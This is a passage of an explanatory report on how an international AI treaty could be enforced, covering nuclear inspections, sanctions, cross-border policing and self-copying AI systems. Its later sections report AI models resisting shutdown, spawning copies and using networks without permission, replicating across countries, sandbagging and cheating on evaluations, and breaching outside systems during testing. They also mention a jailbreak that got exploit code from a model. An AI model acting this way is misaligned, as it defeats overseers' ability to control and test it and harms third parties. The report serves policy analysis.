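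The main concern is Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but the agency has been unable to do so since June 2025. Its head, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. At the Security Council in October 2026, he called access "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

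Iran blames the countries that attacked it. After further American and Israeli strikes in February 2026, which killed its supreme leader, Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to protect confidential data. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect.

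Iran hid nuclear work long before anyone bombed it, so its complaint does not fully explain its record. But a government has good reason to refuse inspectors if their findings could help an enemy choose targets. MIRI's treaty would create this problem by design, because its agency would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, the two governments most able to attack an AI facility elsewhere.

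### Public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, has about 40 members, including the United States and China. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, so it relies mainly on its public black and grey lists.

FATF tells governments to make their banks apply stricter checks to business with countries on its black list and, in the worst cases, to restrict that business. It does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, but many banks make them anyway because their own regulators could punish them for handling criminal money. Payments become slower and more expensive, and some banks stop dealing with the country. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces foreign capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

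Governments respond to this pressure. Pakistan went onto the grey list in 2018 and came off in 2022, after completing a 34-point plan. The United Arab Emirates came off in about two years. The lists work because private banks do most of the punishing to protect themselves, so FATF does not have to persuade governments to punish each country separately. Chip makers, cloud computing companies and insurers might respond in the same way to a list of countries with poor AI controls.

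FATF's record also has limits. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years without giving up the conduct that put them there, because they already trade little with the countries that apply the checks. FATF's members suspended Russia in February 2023 after it invaded Ukraine, but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked them to. The process is also slow, because FATF decides on listings three times a year and usually gives a country a year to correct its faults first. That pace may be adequate for improving a weak regulator, but it is far too slow to stop a training run.

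### The veto in practice

No permanent member of the Security Council has ever been under UN sanctions, since each can veto them. Permanent members also protect friendly states, and which states they protect changes over time. Russia voted for the sanctions on North Korea for years, but on 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them, while China abstained. The panel had eight members and dated from 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. By the time of the veto, according to the American and South Korean governments, Russia was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine.

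The sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date and lifting them would have taken a new vote. A single veto ended the panel because it needed renewal every year. Designers of an AI agency should therefore avoid giving inspectors a mandate that expires unless every permanent member agrees to extend it.

The 2015 deal with Iran went further by reversing the effect of the veto. UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto only to bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China objected and refused to recognise them, so the procedure restored the sanctions without making every state apply them.

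A similar rule could help against a smaller country that broke an AI treaty, but getting the United States or China to accept one for themselves would be much harder. They lead in AI, so they are the countries most able to commit a serious violation, and either could also protect a partner that hosted data centres for its companies. Consensus rules have the same effect as a veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists.

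New START is probably the closest guide to what would happen if the United States or China turned inspectors away. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could check the other as before, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No neutral body could order the inspections to resume, and each country could threaten little except to withdraw its own cooperation, which made verification worse for both.

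### What a violator would weigh

A government thinking of breaking an AI treaty has to consider how much it would gain, how likely others are to catch it, how severe the penalty would be, and whether the penalty would arrive before the project is finished.

Suppose a government values a forbidden AI model at 100 points and expects a 60-point penalty if caught. If the penalty comes only after the model is finished, a 50% chance of detection leaves an expected gain of 100 − (0.5 × 60) = 70 points. Certain detection still leaves a gain of 40. Better inspectors cannot make cheating a net loss here, because the government keeps the model and the penalty is smaller than the model's value.

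Suppose other states can stop the project before it is finished. The government then gains 100 points only if nobody catches it, and loses 60 if somebody does. At a 50% chance of detection, its expected gain falls to (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 60) = 20 points, and above 62.5% it should expect a loss. Stopping the project quickly therefore matters more than imposing severe penalties, especially if the finished system is powerful enough to protect its owner from them.

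The gain also depends on what the government believes. If its leaders think a superintelligence might destroy their own country, they have much less reason to build one. A shared understanding of the danger would help deter cheating even if the penalties stayed the same.

At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a month and one of 10²⁷ nearly ten months. A secret project would also need time for experiments and failed attempts. Other states might therefore have anywhere from a few days to several months to respond.

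| Response | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | Years, in the cases of North Korea and Iran | The veto |
| Public listing | Usually more than a year | Little effect on isolated states; large powers can avoid it |
| Ban on chip exports | Days to announce, but months or years to hurt | Does not affect chips the state already has |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours for chemical weapons; about a week under MIRI's treaty | Can confirm a violation but cannot stop it |
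| Remote shut-off built into chips | Potentially hours or days | Versions that can resist a capable government do not exist yet |
| Sabotage or air strikes | Hours or days, if planned in advance | Risk of war |

Only the last two could reliably stop a short training run, and the remote shut-off is not available yet. The slower penalties might still discourage a government that depends on trade, or a company that could not sell the resulting model. They would do little to deter a government that expected the model to change the balance of power, so it would be safer to prevent such a government from acquiring large numbers of unmonitored chips in the first place.

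### Using force

Attacking a data centre without the Security Council's approval would normally be illegal, but governments sometimes attack without approval. In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, and the Council unanimously condemned the raid. Historians still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon or pushed Iraq into the larger secret programme that inspectors discovered a decade later.

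The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites had similarly mixed results. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025, which no inspectorate could have done. Advocates of the strikes can reasonably say that Iran was enriching uranium close to weapons grade while inspectors watched. But the attacks also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium, and after two rounds of bombing, outsiders know less about the most dangerous material than they did before.

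An attack on an AI project would probably achieve less, unless it came early. Bombs can destroy chips and power supplies, which take months or years to replace, but the developer may already have copied the model's weights to another site. An attack would work best during training, but that is also when outsiders are least sure what the developer is building.

The risk of escalation would be much greater if the target belonged to the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. Some strategists hope that the threat of attack would deter both countries from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It adapts the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return.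 In this version, the deterrent is that rivals could sabotage a country's data centres.

Hatz also describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. The two ideas conflict, because if a country can credibly threaten to retaliate, its rivals will be less willing to sabotage a dangerous project.

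A nuclear attack is also much easier to recognise than a bid for superintelligence. A rival would have to decide, from incomplete evidence, when an ordinary training run had become a threat. Deterrence would fail if it waited too long, but acting too soon might start a war over a model being trained for a commercial chatbot. A cyberattack is less provocative than bombing, but it is less certain to work, and the victim may blame the wrong country.

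### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of this evidence comes from nuclear inspections, and some critics think little of it applies to AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argued that the two technologies are too different. Horowitz and Kahn's AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) develops the objection further. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, so a group of exporters can control who gets one. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese companies to catch up in chip-making eventually.

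They add that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Broad restrictions on AI would therefore sacrifice much more than restrictions on uranium. They would rather improve existing safety and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That approach would suit most commercial AI, but standards bodies have no good way to deal with a powerful government that refuses to cooperate.

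Horowitz and Kahn's most interesting objection is that the military value of AI rises gradually as systems improve, whereas even one old nuclear bomb puts a country in a very different position from a country with none. If they are right, a small violation brings only a small advantage, and slow penalties such as trade restrictions may be enough to deter it. But if superintelligence would suddenly give its owner a lasting lead, AI is more like nuclear weapons and slow penalties would fail. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this is possible but call superintelligence "ambiguous and unproven".

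Belfield defends the IAEA's record against Mike Watson's argument that the agency had "already failed" as a model. He says most assessments consider it remarkably successful. He adds that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, yet 92% of UN member states now belong to it.

Membership figures are weak evidence that inspections work, since North Korea was a member for 20 years. The small number of nuclear states is stronger evidence. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation* quotes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of the countries he named (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) have never built any, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them. Inspections are only part of the explanation, because American security guarantees also gave several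 of these countries less reason to want a bomb.

Belfield is right about slow beginnings, but that may not help an AI agency. The IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted the Additional Protocol 40 years later, after Iraq had exposed the weakness of its inspections. An AI agency that improved this slowly would be too late for the developments it was meant to control.

Another serious difference is that a model's weights can be copied. Inspectors at least know how much of Iran's uranium is missing, but they would not know how many copies of a model to look for. The nuclear comparison is therefore much more useful for controlling chips and training than for controlling finished models.

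Private ownership seems less of an obstacle than disagreement about the danger, since the OPCW already inspects private chemical plants. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that comparing the two technologies can still be useful where they differ, partly as a warning against plans that failed.

In 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to research by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible in 1968, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers likewise agree that restraint would benefit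 them all.

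## How would it handle a case that spans several countries?

Police can usually act only inside their own country, but a single AI incident may involve several. Suppose a small company in country A trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company keeps a backup of the weights with a storage company in country B. A former contractor living in A steals the backup. He rents a server in country C under a false name, runs the model there, and uses it to break into hospitals in country D, where doctors can no longer open patient records. This case is easier than one in which the model can move without him, because the contractor moves every copy.

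### From the hospitals back to the developer

D's police can collect evidence from the hospitals and tell local network operators to block the addresses behind the attack. The addresses belong to a hosting company in C, where D's police have no powers. They can ask the company for help, but it may refuse, and C's privacy law may require it to.

The formal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence for it. A prosecutor in D drafts a request, and D's justice ministry sends it to its counterpart in C. Officials there check it and pass it to a prosecutor or judge, who orders the company to hand over its records. The records then go back the same way. According to the European Commission's *E-evidence*, the process takes ten months on average. C can refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. Refusal is unlikely in a case about an attack on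 hospitals, but it could easily happen if D's only complaint is that somebody ran an unlicensed model.

Stopping the attack may be much quicker than finding out who is behind it. The hosting company can close the account within hours for breach of contract. If the company refuses, only C's authorities can force it to. They could also seize the server, but its owner may have done nothing wrong, so they might prefer to copy its contents and give it back. They would want to make the copy before anyone switched the server off, because some evidence may exist only in its working memory.

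C's records show that the model's weights came from the storage company in B, so D has to send B a new request. B's police could copy or seize the files, but the backup is the developer's lawful property, and deleting it would not affect the contractor's copy. B's records finally lead investigators to the contractor's old login and to A.

A could prosecute the contractor for the theft and the attack. D could charge him too, because the harm happened there, but A would have to agree to arrest and extradite him. Many countries do not extradite their own citizens, though they may put them on trial at home. A's regulators could also investigate whether the developer had protected the weights properly. D could fine the developer, but would struggle to collect if the company had no property there.

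| What D wants | Who can order it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the hosting company | A court or prosecutor in C | About 10 months |
| Shutdown of the server | C's authorities, or the company itself | Hours if the company agrees, possibly months if not |
| Records from the storage company | A court or prosecutor in B | About 10 more months |
| Seizure of the stored weights | B's courts and police | Probably months |
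| Arrest of the contractor | A's police and courts | Days if A acts itself; extradition can take years |

The delays add up because D does not know it needs B's help until C has answered. Two average requests take 20 months, and the storage company may have deleted its access logs by then. D can ask a country to preserve data while it prepares a formal request, but only once it knows which country to ask.

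The European Union has shortened the wait for its members. Since 18 August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state has been able to send an order directly to a service provider in another. The provider must answer within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, so two orders in a row would take at most 20 days, or 16 hours in an emergency. The older European procedure allows up to 120 days for each. An authority can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, extendable to 90, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

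These orders apply to a provider wherever it stores its data, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Companies based outside the EU that offer services there must appoint a representative in the EU to receive orders. But the new rules cover only evidence and give nobody the power to shut down a server or arrest a suspect in another country. On the day the rules took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported that there were still significant gaps in how the Netherlands and many other member states had implemented them.

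An AI agency could apply the same idea more widely by getting governments to agree to certain requests in advance. A treaty could require C to suspend a suspicious server within 24 hours and settle any dispute afterwards. A chip register would show who owned the server, and if hosting companies had to check their customers' identities, their records might show who had rented it. The agency would still need C's police if the company refused, and A's police to make the arrest.

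### What INTERPOL and Europol can do

INTERPOL, with 196 member countries, most resembles a world police force, but its officers cannot arrest anyone. It runs a secure communications network and shared databases, and it circulates notices on behalf of its members. If D wanted the contractor, it could ask for a Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to find a person and hold them for possible extradition. Each country decides what legal weight to give the notice. American police, for example, cannot arrest someone on a Red Notice alone.

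INTERPOL's constitution also bars it from political, military, religious or racial matters. INTERPOL could help with the hospital attack because it is an ordinary crime, but it would probably have to stay out if D accused A's army of training a forbidden model.

Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague, also leaves arrests and searches to national forces. It compares the information they send, which might reveal that police in two countries are looking for the same person. It hosts the planning and the control room for joint operations. Another EU agency, Eurojust, does similar work for prosecutors. It helps countries set up joint investigation teams, whose members can share evidence without a new legal request each time. If all four countries in the example belonged to such a team, D could see C's records as soon as C's police had them.

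### The cybercrime treaties

The main treaty on cross-border computer crime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation, adopted in 2001. Countries that join the treaty must outlaw offences such as breaking into computers, be able to preserve and seize electronic evidence, help each other's investigations, and keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States is a party, but China and Russia are not.

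The Budapest Convention would help D with the hospital attack, but it leaves most of the slow procedure in place. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* acknowledges that police powers stop at borders and that very few reported cybercrimes lead to a prosecution or court decision. The protocol would let investigators ask a foreign service provider directly for a customer's identity, and would speed up help in emergencies. Governments adopted it in November 2021, and 52 countries have signed it, but it needs five ratifications to take effect and has only four, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia.

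Some governments also want to supervise the direct requests. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* records that Hungary and Costa Rica require foreign investigators to notify local prosecutors whenever they send one. Costa Rica may also tell the provider to consult its prosecutors before answering. An AI agency that sent orders directly to data centres could face similar conditions.

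The United Nations adopted a second treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, after Russia pressed for one. It would set common rules for sharing electronic evidence and create its own round-the-clock network of contacts. It could eventually cover countries outside the Budapest system, such as India, which signed in September 2026. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States had not signed. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments have not even agreed on how outside groups may take part in the members' meetings.

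Ratification alone may not secure much cooperation either. Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony for the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, has declared that it will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

Neither treaty makes it a crime to train or run a powerful AI model, but their rules on evidence extend beyond the offences they list. The Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, and the UN convention covers any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. An AI treaty could therefore require its members to set a maximum sentence of at least four years for illegal training. Investigators could then use the existing contacts and procedures if the country receiving the request had also made illegal training a crime.

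### What joint police operations have achieved

Police have sometimes worked around these limits by preparing for a long time and then acting in many countries at once. Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold other criminals access to them. German police began investigating it in 2018. In January 2021, authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of its infrastructure, which ran on several hundred servers around the world. Europol and Eurojust coordinated the operation, and Ukrainian police arrested two suspects.

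The infected computers regularly contacted Emotet's servers for instructions. Once police controlled the servers, they used them to send the computers an update, which removed the malicious program in April. By mid-November, about ten months after the takedown, the network was back because another criminal group's software had begun installing a new version.

Operation Endgame began in May 2024 with an attack on several programs that criminals use to install other malicious software. In three days, police took down or disrupted more than 100 servers in ten countries, seized over 2,000 internet domains and arrested four people. One of the programs, Bumblebee, reappeared in October. Police responded with further operations, taking down about 300 servers in May 2025 and more than 1,000 that November. They now treat the work as a continuing campaign.

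An AI agency could copy the method of acting everywhere on the same day, since a raid in one country warns suspects in the others. Controlling the servers would be less useful than it was against Emotet. Police could remove Emotet from infected computers because a few central machines controlled them, but separate copies of an AI model can run without any central machine. If C shut down the contractor's server, he could rent another and upload an 800-gigabyte model in less than two hours at one gigabit per second. Arresting him would therefore achieve more than taking his server.

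The agency would have one advantage over the police who fought Emotet. Criminals can run a network like Emotet on almost any cheap server, but a large AI model needs expensive chips that fewer companies rent out. If those companies checked their customers carefully, the contractor would find it harder to start again.

The long preparation is a more serious problem. German police spent more than two years on Emotet, while a banned training run might last only days or weeks. These operations also relied on governments that all wanted the criminals stopped, and suspects in countries that would not cooperate mostly stayed free. A government might also refuse to cooperate if the suspect was its leading AI company.

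### When one state acts alone

A government that controls the developer can act much faster. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two models it had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. This took until about midnight, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

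The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side, as described by the former White House adviser David Sacks. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. He also said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable.

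Anthropic called the finding narrow and said that other public models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government had not published the evidence for its own conclusion.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce had used a type of confidential letter that tells a company it needs a licence for a particular export. Earlier letters mostly covered sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the weights.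 Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on the answers. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but its order covered foreigners from every country. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

Other governments learned about the order when their citizens did. Two Dutch members of parliament, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026), asked in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* whether Europeans had lost access purely because of an American decision, with no say and no right of appeal. The state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed this on 31 August in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* and added that users everywhere had lost access. The US government had not warned the Dutch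 government.

Aerdts also said that no European model was as good, though freely available models were getting close. The direct damage to Dutch companies would be limited because the controls had ended and good alternatives existed, but a future cut-off might do more harm. Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* reported that the European Commission said only that it was studying the effects and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. A European Parliament committee questioned an Anthropic employee on 14 July, two weeks after the controls ended.

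Anthropic and the US government settled the matter between themselves. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, but made no similar promise to the other countries whose citizens it had cut off.

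Some Europeans saw the episode as proof that Washington could switch off their AI whenever it liked. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought it more likely that the government had a genuine safety concern and used the only legal tool it had. The models were, after all, just as unavailable to Americans. Even if so, one government made the decision for everyone, based on evidence that nobody else could examine.

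The order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled the only authorised way to use the models. The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That seems too strong for a model that runs on its developer's own service, but it is right about weights that somebody has already copied. If country A had ordered its developer to switch off the stolen model, the contractor's server in C would have kept running.

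An international agency could give other countries a say, but it would have to decide whether to do so before or after the shutdown. Under the thirty-day rule for emergency changes in MIRI's draft treaty, they could have their say afterwards. By comparison, the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days.

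## What changes when the AI system can copy or hide itself?

In the hospital case, police could end the attack by arresting the contractor, because the stolen model stayed where it was unless he moved it. A system that could copy itself might continue the attack after his arrest.

Police usually assume that a suspect is one person in one place. Fingerprints distinguish one person from another, an alibi in Lyon rules out a robbery in Lagos at the same time, and a suspect in jail can't rob another shop. If the suspect is an AI system that can copy itself, an agency may not know which system it has caught or where the other copies are. Deleting one copy may achieve nothing, and the system may behave differently when inspectors test it in a laboratory.

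### One AI system or many?

Suppose ten companies each hold a copy of the same model. One company fine-tunes its copy, training it a little further for a special purpose. Each company then runs 100 copies at once, which engineers call instances. An investigator could count ten files, two versions, ten responsible companies or 1,000 instances. All these counts are correct, but an agency would count files if it wanted to delete the model, versions if it wanted to test it, and companies if it wanted to bring charges.

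Investigators could easily match exact copies of an AI system by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a list of banned hashes would miss every fine-tuned version. Investigators could instead compare the weights directly, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to the original, but heavier retraining would make the resemblance harder to detect.

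In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two legal tasks. "Thin" identification ties each action to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into units with lasting, coherent goals, so that the right one can be penalized.

Their main example is an invented case set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which work with agents built by several other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

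Thick identification is harder because one model file does not correspond to one set of goals. Agents from different companies may work towards the same end, while two copies of one model may have conflicting instructions. Penalising one copy will not deter another that is indifferent to the first one's fate. There is a little evidence about how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy.

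Existing law does not settle the question either. California requires frontier developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, but Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute the evasion when a model runs as millions of instances.

An enforcement agency would first need thin identification, which links an AI system's actions to a person or organisation, because courts can try only people and organisations. The agency could then charge an owner without deciding how many AI systems were involved. Thick identification, which distinguishes one AI system from another, would matter more if no human controlled the system, because the law would then have to influence the system directly.

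### Registering AI agents

To solve both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a company owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A public registry would list each A-corp, its owners and a public key, a number that anyone can use to check a digital signature. An agent would sign its transactions with a matching secret key. The other side could then check within a fraction of a second whether the agent had authority to spend, for example, up to $10,000 on a particular kind of goods. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way.

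Each valid signature would lead to a human owner, which would provide thin identification. Thick identification would come indirectly, through incentives. Agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. An agent that controlled the secret key would have reason to share it only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste the assets or commit offences the A-corp would have to pay for. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of money. The law could treat each surviving A-corp as one agent without knowing how many AI systems were inside it.

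Karnow's 1996 registry relied on commercial pressure, but Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration would fail. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its credentials beforehand. Some agents would give false identities, criminals would prefer not to check, and some honest businesses would avoid the expense of checking. The law would have to require agents to register and businesses to check them, perhaps by making businesses that don't check share liability for any harm. Countries would also have to recognise one another's registries, and an international agency could set minimum standards for recognition.

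It is less clear how much a registry would help against a system that does not register. Arbel and colleagues compare escaped weights to "DNA in a test tube" because the weights can do nothing until somebody runs them. A seller of the computing power needed to run them would be wary of an unregistered customer, because the law would not protect the seller if the deal went wrong.

This argument works well for very large models, which few companies can host. For smaller ones, the registry would need to cover almost every seller. If 95% of sellers checked credentials, a system that tried sellers at random would need about 20 attempts on average, which software could make in minutes. The system could also pay a person to register for it, as Wintermute works through a front man in Gibson's novel, or break into computers instead of renting them. And a fine cannot take more than an A-corp owns,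 so it would do little to deter an A-corp that has $10,000 and could do millions of dollars of damage.

A registry would still help investigators sort cases. If nearly all lawful agents carried credentials, an agent without them would attract attention, like a car without number plates. Investigators would then have to find out where it was running.

### Location and speed

An AI system may not have a single location. One conversation with a chatbot can move between chips on several continents, and engineers can split a model across many machines. A search warrant usually names a place, so police would need to find every machine and get legal authority in every country that had one.

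Palisade Research showed in May 2026 how quickly an AI system that copies itself could increase the number of countries involved in an investigation. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that, after a single instruction, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba spread across computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had deliberately put security flaws in the computers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that each successful step took about 50 minutes and that crossing a border was as easy for the model as moving within a region. If each formal request for evidence took ten months, an investigator who followed the model through three foreign countries, one after another, would need two and a half years.

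The copying itself can be much quicker. A one-terabyte model (about 500 billion weights at two bytes each) contains 8 × 10¹² bits. A fast 10-gigabit link carries 10¹⁰ bits a second, so the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link | 13 minutes |
| One step in Palisade's experiment | About 50 minutes |
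| Notice under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases |
| Notice of a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
| Normal notice for access under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection under MIRI's draft treaty | About a week |
| Formal request for evidence from another country | 10 months on average |

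Even two hours is enough to send nine copies of the model over that link. Under the chemical weapons procedure, the notice period is followed by a further delay, because the host can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it inside the site. These periods are reasonable for a chemical plant, which cannot be moved overnight. To stop a model from spreading, an agency would have to order the hosting company to disconnect the machine before an inspection, or keep inspectors on site permanently.

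### Recalling published weights

Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, the developer of an open-weight model cannot switch it off for everyone, because people keep the copies they have downloaded even if the developer takes down the original file. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the developer cannot patch these copies when somebody finds a weakness. Users can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

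The number of altered versions makes a recall even harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users were increasingly making their own versions. A recall order that named only the original would miss these versions. Extending the order to every model derived from it would require a test for how much of the original remained.

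Gomes also argues that restrictions can make matters worse. People who cannot get a model openly may turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where regulators see less of what they do. Restrictions would also hit poorer countries hard. According to research Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only one that people can adapt and run for themselves. Gomes would rather leave model weights in circulation and put safeguards in the chips, though secure versions of those safeguards do not exist yet.

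Gomes's case is strongest for models already public. An agency could still test a new model before its developer published the weights, and delay publication if the results were bad. AISI calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. After publication, the agency could at most ask the main download sites to remove the weights, which would deter casual users more than determined ones.

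### Behaviour under inspection

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a sample of uranium gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is watching. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that frontier models can reliably tell tests from real use. Some models also reason about how to respond. They may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would.

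AISI says that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when researchers tell them to, without doing worse on harmless tasks. But it has seen little evidence of sandbagging outside controlled settings.

Suppose a model would behave dangerously in 10 out of 100 situations. If it recognises 90% of those 10 as tests and behaves well in them, inspectors should expect to see one failure instead of ten. More tests of the same kind would give the same misleading rate. Apollo Research (2026) warns that detecting this will become harder, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

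Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that seems to have completed a difficult task may have exploited a flaw in the test instead. Inspectors could therefore overrate some abilities and miss others in the same model.

A model that mistakes the real world for a test can do damage too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during internal testing, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and they treated outside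 systems as part of the exercise.

An agency could rely less on staged tests by studying records of ordinary use, which it could demand from a developer that runs its own model. If a copy were running on an unknown server, the agency would not have these records and would have no one to ask for them.

### Evidence on self-replication

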